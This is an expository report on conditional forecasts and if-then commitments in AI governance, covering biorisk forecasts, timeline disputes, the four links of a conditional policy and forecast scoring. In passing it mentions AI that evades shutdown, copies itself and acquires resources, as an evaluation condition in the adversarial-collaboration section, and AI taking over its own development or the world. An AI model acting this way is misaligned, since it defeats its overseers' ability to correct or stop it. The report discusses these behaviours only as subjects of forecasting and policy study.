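# Conditional forecasts and policy triggers as a basis for AI governance

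## Forecasts with dates, forecasts with conditions

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if a stated condition holds, with no claim about whether it will hold. A dated forecast is a prediction that an event will happen by a given time. AI governance draws on both. Much of the public argument about advanced AI is about dates, and people who expect very powerful systems within two years rarely want the same laws as people who expect them in thirty. Some researchers have therefore proposed basing policy on conditional forecasts, which would mean agreeing now on what to do if a certain capability appears while leaving open when, or whether, it will.

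The capabilities in question are those of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what such a model can do. An evaluation may be a written exam for the model, or a laboratory trial in which volunteers attempt a task with its help. In policy, evaluations are used to show whether a model has crossed a threshold set beforehand.

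### One risk in three forms

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how large language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One of their yardsticks was the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam on troubleshooting virology experiments that five teams of virologists had also taken. The same worry about AI and epidemics can take three forms:

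- Dated forecast: AI will match the best of the five teams on this test, but not until after 2030.
- Conditional forecast: if AI matches that team, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 1.5%, against a baseline of 0.3%.
- If-then commitment: if a model matches that team, its developer will release it only with safeguards that reliably stop users from getting its help with a dangerous pathogen.

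The first is what most participants expected, and the second gives the median expert's answers. The third adapts an example from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is observed, so it is a decision rather than a prediction. Several AI companies have published such commitments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them as a key part of the companies' safety frameworks.

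The dated forecast has already proved wrong. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants expected.

Careful forecasters, though, usually spread probability over many years and quote the median, which is harder to refute than a single date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's timelines had shortened slightly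 again by August. If the milestone arrives in 2030, that alone won't prove the mid-2028 median wrong, since half the probability lay later. Only a run of such forecasts can show a bias, and recent runs do show one. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best track records in geopolitical forecasting) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

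A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. If no model had matched the virologists, the 1.5% forecast would have been void. The condition was met, since the question assumed this test result in the first quarter of 2026 and o3 had reached that level a year earlier. The forecast outcome is for 2028, but a year without such an epidemic would be weak evidence, because it has a 98.5% chance on one view and a 99.7% chance on the other. An epidemic would favour the 1.5% figure over the 0.3% figure by five to one.

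Vague wording makes matters worse. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five things that a conditional forecast must fix before anyone can settle it. His worked example runs as follows:

| What the forecast must fix | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
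| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Time limit | By June 1, 2029 |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause |

That table contains two dates, and a conditional forecast may contain as many as it needs. It differs from other forecasts because the forecaster takes no position on whether the condition will be met.

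An if-then commitment is a promise, so it can be kept or broken but not true or false. Its maker breaks it by observing the condition and then not acting. If the condition never arises, the maker keeps the promise without having to do anything beyond testing. A company can also keep its promise without doing any good if the test score it chose is unrelated to danger. Every sensible if-then commitment is based on a conditional forecast and is only as sound as that forecast.

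The word "unconditional" can be confusing because it has two uses. Forecasters use it for what this report calls a dated forecast. In debates about halting AI development, an "unconditional pause" is a halt that does not depend on evaluation results or any other trigger, while a "conditional pause" begins only when a model crosses some threshold. A person can be confident in a dated forecast and still prefer a conditional pause.

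### Popper on prediction and prophecy

In a 1948 address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished conditional scientific predictions from unconditional prophecies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, a prediction has the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place", while a prophecy has the form "Y will take place". Popper was arguing against historicism, the doctrine that social science should foretell the course of history and that politics should then adjust to it. His main example was Marxism.

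Popper accepted that science yields unconditional predictions, such as when an eclipse will occur. Scientists derive them by combining conditional predictions with separate statements that the conditions hold. In Popper's medical example, a doctor knows that people with scarlet fever develop a certain rash, but can conclude that a particular patient will have it only after diagnosing scarlet fever. Without the diagnosis, a prediction of the rash would be a guess, even if it came true.

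"If AI reaches this capability, epidemics become more likely" implies "AI will make epidemics more likely by 2030" only if we can separately show that AI will reach the capability by 2030. Popper thought it was impossible to show such things over long periods in human affairs. He argued that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system comes close to meeting these conditions, but society does not. He also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. This applies more directly to AI, because forecasting when engineers will learn to build something requires predicting future knowledge.

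AI forecasters can reply that they extrapolate measured trends. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, use data from the evaluation group METR on the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete, and they estimate how fast that length doubles. Popper would answer that a trend is not a law and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. So far he looks too strict. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored underestimated the pace of progress, but AI did keep improving, and a forecaster who had assumed continued progress would have done better than one who refused to guess. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one, and they advise decision-makers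 not to rely heavily on particular years. They note that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year.

Popper's distinction supports conditional forecasts less than it may seem to. The conditional predictions he praised rest on tested laws, such as those about boiling water, whereas the 1.5% figure comes from the judgement of 46 people about a situation with no precedent. Leaving out dates removes one large source of error from the forecast but none of the others.

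### How the two kinds fit together

Probability theory joins the two kinds of forecast in a single formula, the law of total probability. Write X for the condition and P(harm | X) for the probability of harm given that X happens. Then

P(harm) = P(X) × P(harm | X) + P(not X) × P(harm | not X).

Suppose an official gives a capability a 0.4 chance of arriving by 2028. She thinks the chance of some serious harm is 0.10 if it arrives and 0.01 if it does not. Her overall probability of harm is

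0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.046.

A sceptical colleague gives the capability only a 0.1 chance by 2028 but agrees with her about everything else. His overall figure is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, less than half of hers. If they argue about how dangerous AI is, they will seem far apart. But once the capability arrives, both should put the risk at 0.10, whatever they believed about 2028, so they can agree today on what to do in that event. She expects to need the plan fairly soon, while he sees a 0.9 chance that it won't be needed by the end of 2028. Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment primer, presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people in roughly these two positions.

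The formula makes this agreement possible, but the two officials might also disagree about the 0.10. The 0.10 might also depend on the date, since defences will be weaker if the capability arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2040. In that case, the officials' disagreement about timing would also affect their conditional forecasts.

The epidemic survey offers a rough check on whether people reason this way. If its medians, a baseline risk of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5%, came from one consistent person, that person gave the capability at most a one-in-five chance of appearing by early 2026, because 0.2 × 1.5% accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once o3 had matched the virologists, that person should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a panel of 77 superforecasters,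 biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%.

It was a different panel, with a slightly broader definition of the outcome, so the comparison is loose. But it fits a worrying pattern for anyone who relies on conditional forecasts, in which a test result can seem alarming as a hypothesis and ordinary once it has happened. Either the first panel overrated the test or the second was slow to react to it, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

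### The four links of a conditional policy

A policy needs more than a believable conditional forecast. Let Y be the harm and Z the response. Then four things have to be true:

1. Someone can observe X.
2. X predicts Y.
3. Z reduces Y.
4. The people responsible can complete Z in time.

The policy fails if any one link fails. If each link held independently with probability 0.8, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.41.

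On the first link, the ideal test for a weapons capability would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test, so, as the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, testers use harmless stand-ins for the pathogen or, far more often, exam questions. A model may perform better outside the test, when other people give it different prompts or more tools, so Karnofsky suggests that experienced researchers make a serious effort to get the best possible performance from it. A model may also do well in the test only because it has memorised similar problems. The test tasks are generally easier than the real one too, so passing them does not prove that a model has the dangerous capability. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, acting when evaluations suggest that the capability is near,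 before it is clearly present. He concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out the capability entirely.

The second link looks weaker after a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were finished by 5.2% of those with language models and the internet and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster on the panel of Parry and colleagues had expected 27% and 12%. Models thus gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory, within months of a model matching top virologists on a written test. Models have improved a great deal since, so we can't infer from the trial what current ones can do, but it does show that the choice of X matters. The panel treated this kind of trial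 as informative. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the group with models succeeded, against 5% of the others, the median forecaster raised their estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Forecasts of the third link are encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 1.25%, but fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies took measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These are opinions, and no one has measured the safeguards' effect. But officials can use forecasts like these. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because they can learn little from an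 event's probability alone about whether anything they did would change it.

The fourth link makes dates matter again, because safeguards take time to put in place. A company can add a filter to its model in weeks, but a screening law in every major economy takes years, and the virology result arrived more than five years before most of the experts expected it. The safeguards have to be ready within the lead time, the interval between a model crossing the threshold and the harm becoming possible. Karnofsky deals with a short lead time by adding a second promise, to delay deployment or development until the safeguards are ready. He also expects companies to plan ahead by estimating how many years away the capability is, which is a dated forecast. Abaluck doubts that waiting for a demonstrated capability is safe, since a dangerous change may already have happened in some ability that nobody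 was measuring. He would have regulators act on the forecast probability of disaster instead. People who disagree about when X will arrive can still sign the same if-then commitment, but they have to agree on how long Z takes and on whether there will be that much time between X and the harm.

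## The argument for conditional forecasts, premise by premise

The case for basing AI policy on conditional forecasts usually runs like this:

1. Dated forecasts about AI disagree widely and change often.
2. People who disagree about dates can agree on conditional forecasts.
3. Policy needs only the conditional forecasts.
4. Someone will see the condition in time to respond.

If all four premises are true, a legislature can stop arguing about when dangerous systems will arrive and specify what should happen when they do. The AI newsletter Transformer made nearly this argument after the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It recommended if-then commitments as a way around debates about "if or when certain capabilities will arise". Premise 1 provides only a motive for using conditional forecasts, since someone could think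 that forecasting dates is hopeless and still deny that conditional forecasts are any better.

### Premise 1: the dates disagree and keep moving

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, puts his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord contrasts the two in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on how to plan when the date is uncertain. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that is doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years.

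Larger groups are just as divided. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by a team that includes the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, draws on monthly forecasts from 339 experts, and disagreement between experts makes up about half of the variation in those forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81%. Forecasts also depend on how the questions are worded. The 2047 date for machines that outperform people comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The answers shifted so much with the phrasing of the questions that, as the research group Convergence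 Analysis points out, Grace and her colleagues warned against treating even the averages as a reliable guide.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group around Kokotajlo and Lifland, show how quickly a careful forecast can change. After a small revision in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues felt somewhat more confident because their evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

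They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The new date could easily change again, because it depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

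They have also changed their assessment of their own best-known scenario. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI takes over its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update raised this to 75%. By November the group thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Partly because these assessments use different measures, someone who wanted to call the scenario too fast or too slow could have found support for either within the year.

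Other forecasts that named a date failed outright in 2026, most of all in mathematics. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checking programs. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

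| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize standing | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | Todd |
| A further Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 | 10% chance (superforecasters) | November 2026 | Williams |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
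| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 | Todd |

Todd predicted higher scores on both tests than most of the other forecasters did, so their forecasts were further off. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

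Forecasters' bias towards predicting slow progress on capabilities is worse for a legislature than disagreement among them. If their forecasts were scattered evenly around the truth, officials could use the average, but they can't rely on a median that is 28 years late.

On the other hand, people disagree less than their headline dates suggest. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but Ord reproduces a distribution in which he leaves a 10% chance that AI will take more than 25 years to become at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030. When Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra drew their full distributions in 2023, the curves overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. By the time Ord compared them, Kokotajlo's had moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord suspects that many disputes come from people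 describing different parts of the same curve. For example, an activist who warns that the world could change within a few years may have the same distribution in mind as an official who thinks ten to twenty years is more likely.

So premise 1 is true of the dates people quote. Asking for whole distributions would remove some of the disagreement, but the remaining range is so wide that, in Ord's view, a policymaker could fairly summarise it as having no idea when.

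### Premise 2: agreeing on what follows

Real people may not agree about the danger as readily as the two officials in the example.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to testing this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together. It brought together a small group of people worried about AI and a small group of sceptics for eight weeks, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. For each question, they estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe this century if the answer was yes and if it was no. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

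AI companies have since considered conditions of this kind for their if-then commitments. But the participants estimated that even the best questions would close only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Both groups could assume the same test result and still disagree widely about what it meant.

The study also gives premise 2 some support. When the organisers extended the horizon to a thousand years, the groups' estimates of serious harm from AI came much closer together, so part of their apparent disagreement about whether harm would come was about how soon it would come. The organisers had also picked people for their opposing views, so ordinary officials might converge more easily.

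A larger exercise had already run into the same difficulty. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Their estimates of AI risk did not converge after months of debate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 short-term questions and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, so the results did not show which group to believe. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

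The Riemann proof provided an unplanned test. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had told a story about an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called the proof the result people had named in advance as the canary in the coal mine, and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but also that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, leaving models that can prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Everyone could see that the condition had been met, but they had never agreed on what would follow from it, and the proof did not settle that disagreement.

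Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from a physical theory. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no comparable past cases and no such theory, so they fall back on personal judgement. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because extinction can happen at most once, and so nobody can check whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk of it from a 0.01% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons its citizens could accept before it restricts what they may do, and they don't think these estimates qualify.

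The objection is to unconditional probabilities of extinction, but adding a condition does not answer it. It is weaker for outcomes that are nearer and more ordinary. A laboratory trial of novices, for example, has a comparison group and produces a result within weeks, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. A forecast about such a trial is more trustworthy because it covers less, and someone must still judge what success in the laboratory implies about the risk of epidemics.

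A better defense of premise 2 is that people can agree on a response without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support it. If the safeguard cost $50 billion, the break-even point would be 10%, and only the second person should support it. Premise 2 therefore holds up fairly well for cheap responses such as testing, security and screening. It mostly fails for halting development, because that decision depends on the size of the conditional risk, which is what people disagree about.

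Leaving out the date may also leave forecasters with the questions they are worst at answering. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them on technical questions, by taking capability trends seriously, and have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. A typical conditional forecast has a technical condition, but the harm depends on who misuses a model, how governments react and how well hospitals or power grids cope. The forecasters' correct prediction about GDP and employment is a reason not to be too pessimistic, although predicting little change over two years is easier than predicting what a new capability would do.

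### Premise 3: doing without the date

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes that researchers and officials draw up a blueprint for AI policy. In the passage that Transformer quotes, the blueprint "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible responses. These conditions include both model capabilities and demonstrated harms. Narayanan, one of the co-authors, can consistently reject a probability of extinction as a reason for action today and still want a plan for when a model does something specific and alarming.

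A rule such as "if a model passes this test, its developer must secure it" contains no date, so nobody can discredit it by pointing out that a predicted date has passed. Ord, in the Forethought essay, expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly, because so many of them heard of the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further than the blueprint. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that updates to timelines rarely matter to anyone with a strong intervention, and that a plan upset by every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people drop projects that would peak in 2029 for quicker and worse ones. But she also opposes waiting for a condition to be met. She thinks the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and she wants an indefinite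 pause on frontier development now. She therefore accepts premise 3's claim that policy can do without dates, but rejects the if-then commitments people usually draw from it.

Several readers of Elmore's post disagreed, mostly about tactics. One, tlevin, pointed out that forecasts bear on whether the current US administration will make the key decisions, when philanthropists should spend their money, and whether the most important models will resemble today's closely enough for current safety research to apply. Another cited the researcher Carl Shulman's worry that campaigning for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore replied that trying to time this is too clever, and that people need time to get used to the idea before a crisis. David Manheim, who mostly sided with her, argued that if catastrophe is coming, the same measures are needed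 whether it is five or seven years away, but the timing greatly affects how to win support for them.

Manheim's distinction works for a two-year gap but not for a thirty-year one. A pause that begins decades before any danger forgoes decades of medical and economic benefits, most of which would be kept if it began only a year before. Elmore's proposal doesn't require an exact date, but it assumes that the danger is fairly near.

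In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht makes the strongest case that timing matters for politics. He argues that AI legislation advances mainly during brief windows, such as the weeks after a first major misuse or a first visible wave of job losses, and that only groups that have already prepared can use them. He blames some of the defeats of 2023 and 2024 on campaigners who ignored their own community's forecasts. For instance, they backed laws that singled out models by the computing power used to train them while that measure was becoming less precise. He wants each organisation to commit to one trajectory and build its alliances around it, so that the movement as a whole covers many. Ord would instead have planners spread their efforts across the range of possible dates, with extra weight on early arrival because the world is least prepared for it. Both approaches require deciding how many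 organisations or how much money to assign to each possibility, which is impossible without at least a rough probability.

Governments face the same problem when they prepare. Suppose a system to screen orders for synthetic DNA costs $20 million to set up today and would save $100 million if a dangerous capability arrived by 2028. The system is worth funding if the chance of that is above 20%. The official who gave the capability a 40% chance should fund it and her colleague who gave it 10% should not, even though they agree on how dangerous it would be. They can agree on a rule for what to do when the capability arrives and still disagree about whether to fund the system that the rule depends on.

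A longer list of conditions makes this worse. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning, in which planners test a strategy against several possible futures. But it concedes that few strategies will work in all of them, so planners must judge which futures are likelier. The number of possible futures also grows quickly as variables are added. One study of European competition law that it reviews used six variables, which gave 486 combinations. Another used 14, which gave more than 15 million, and reached four scenarios only after experts were asked which values they thought likely. Any blueprint that maps conditions to responses must leave out nearly every condition, and whoever chooses which ones to include is using probabilities, even if they don't write them down.

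#### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate science shows what can happen when nobody writes down how likely a forecast's conditions are. Since 2011 researchers have projected warming with four Representative Concentration Pathways, each describing a different course for greenhouse gases up to 2100. Each projection is a conditional forecast of how much the planet will probably warm if concentrations follow a given pathway. The designers attached no probabilities to the pathways. The highest one, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it implies by 2100, and leads to between four and five degrees Celsius of warming above pre-industrial levels.

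RCP8.5 came without a probability, but many studies of climate damage labelled it "business as usual", so readers took it for the future that would arrive unless governments did more. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the pathway required coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century, and that existing policies pointed to about three degrees of warming. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of it, and argued that it was still the most useful pathway for planning up to mid-century. Both sides accepted what would happen to the climate if concentrations rose as far as RCP8.5 assumed, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

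The climatologist Stephen Schneider warned of this in 2001, when he criticised an earlier set of emissions scenarios for offering no probabilities. He argued that users would then make up their own.

RCP8.5 remains useful for some purposes. An engineer can use it to test whether a flood barrier would survive a very bad century without asking how likely such a century is. Officials deciding how high to build the barrier do need to know how likely it is, because the money could go to hospitals instead. The *AI 2027* scenario has been misread in a similar way on a smaller scale. It was meant as an illustration, but according to Ord, many news outlets reported it as a prediction. Forecasters who publish a conditional should therefore also give a probability for the condition, even a rough one, because readers will otherwise assume that the most vivid scenario is the most likely.

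Premise 3 is true of a rule's wording but false of nearly everything needed to make the rule effective. Even so, date forecasts have a much smaller role. An official deciding whether to fund a screening system needs to know whether the chance of needing it soon is above or below 20%, and can ignore most of the disagreement between forecasts of 2030 and 2045.

### Premise 4: seeing it in time

The newsletter Transformer supposes that a legislature might need another 24 months if it starts work only after a model crosses a threshold. If it started in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast forward, it would finish in November 2028, at least ten months after the year in which they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. Transformer proposes passing the framework now, which would require companies to write and keep if-then commitments, and leaving specific thresholds out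 of the law until people know more.

The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy is largely about this premise. Many critics of SB 1047 said that no one had yet seen AI cause a catastrophe and that legislation should wait for better scientific understanding. Newsom said that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Bommasani and colleagues offered their blueprint as a way to satisfy both concerns. Officials would decide in advance how to respond to particular evidence, and restrictions would follow if that evidence appeared.

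Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell doubt that evidence will appear on its own. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. A high standard of proof therefore gives AI companies a reason not to look for evidence of harm. The three researchers want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to assess risks, keep records and report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and earlier detection of harm, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much other policy should wait for the results.

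Better reporting won't help if the condition has no clear threshold. Ord compares the approach of human-level AI to hikers walking up into a cloud, who can see it clearly from the valley but can't say which step took them into it. Some researchers think today's models are already inside the cloud. Elmore believes the time to stop came with GPT-4, in 2023. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will still be available.

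## How conditional forecasts are made, scored and valued

The simplest way to get a conditional forecast is to ask for the probability of an outcome Y if a condition X holds, and its probability if X does not. Surveys often ask for P(X) and the overall P(Y) too. The law of total probability links all four, so answers that violate it must contain a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, a catastrophe a 10% chance if the event happens, and the catastrophe a 1% chance overall. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply at least a 2% chance of catastrophe (0.2 × 10%). The survey software used for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) prompted forecasters to revise their answers whenever P(X) × P(Y | X) was larger than P(Y).

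### Trees, networks and markets

A conditional tree extends the pair to several conditions in a row. The forecaster first estimates the overall probability of the final outcome. She then names an event and estimates how likely it is and by what factor it would raise or lower that probability. She does the same for a later event, assuming the first has happened. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance of infection, and then learning that the same person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A starting estimate of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

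Trees are a simple kind of Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it and a table of conditional probabilities for each event. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 0.3 chance of appearing and a theft of the model has a 0.1 chance, independently. Let the chance of a serious attack be 0.08 if both happen, 0.02 if only the capability appears, and 0.005 without the capability. Then

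P(attack | capability) = 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.026,

P(attack) = 0.3 × 0.026 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0113.

The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If an attack occurs and nobody knows whether the capability was behind it, the probability that the capability exists rises from 0.3 to 0.0078 / 0.0113, or about 0.69. However, a network can require too many judgements from human forecasters. Four yes-or-no events have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, so the network has to stay small or leave out most of the arrows.

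Prediction markets can produce the same kind of number from trades. An ordinary contract pays $1 if Y happens. In a conditional market, the operator cancels every trade and refunds the money if X doesn't happen. A trader who buys at 30 cents can therefore gain or lose only if X happens, so she should buy at that price if she thinks P(Y | X) is above 30%. With enough traders, the price should settle near their shared estimate of P(Y | X), and a second market can produce an estimate of P(Y | not X) in the same way. The gap between the two prices may not measure the effect of X.

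Refunds make contracts with unlikely conditions unattractive to trade. If the trader thinks the 30-cent contract is worth 40 cents, but X has only a 5% chance, her expected profit is half a cent on money that may be tied up for years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly because sports betting attracts more customers.

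### Scoring a forecast that may never count

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the Iowa Senate race of November 2026, superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the betting site Polymarket gave him 43%, so they scored 0.48² = 0.230 and 0.57² = 0.325. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported averages over 16 races of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and 16 races in one election is a small sample, but the calculation is easy to check.

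Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by shading their answers. If someone believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q.

A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met, so if each condition has a 5% chance, only about five out of 100 forecasts will be scored. Forecasters still do best on average by reporting what they believe, but the expected penalty for carelessness shrinks in proportion to the probability of the condition. If the condition has a 2% chance, the expected penalty for an answer that is 20 percentage points off is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008 points, which gives forecasters little reason to work hard on the question.

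Rare outcomes make this much worse. Suppose that, once some condition is met, the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5%, and one forecaster says 1.5% while another says 0.3%. The first has the better expected score by (0.015 − 0.003)² = 0.000144, but on a single question luck typically moves the difference by about 0.003. It would take roughly 1,600 scored forecasts for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, that would require about 16,000 questions, and nobody will ever have a track record like that on AI catastrophes.

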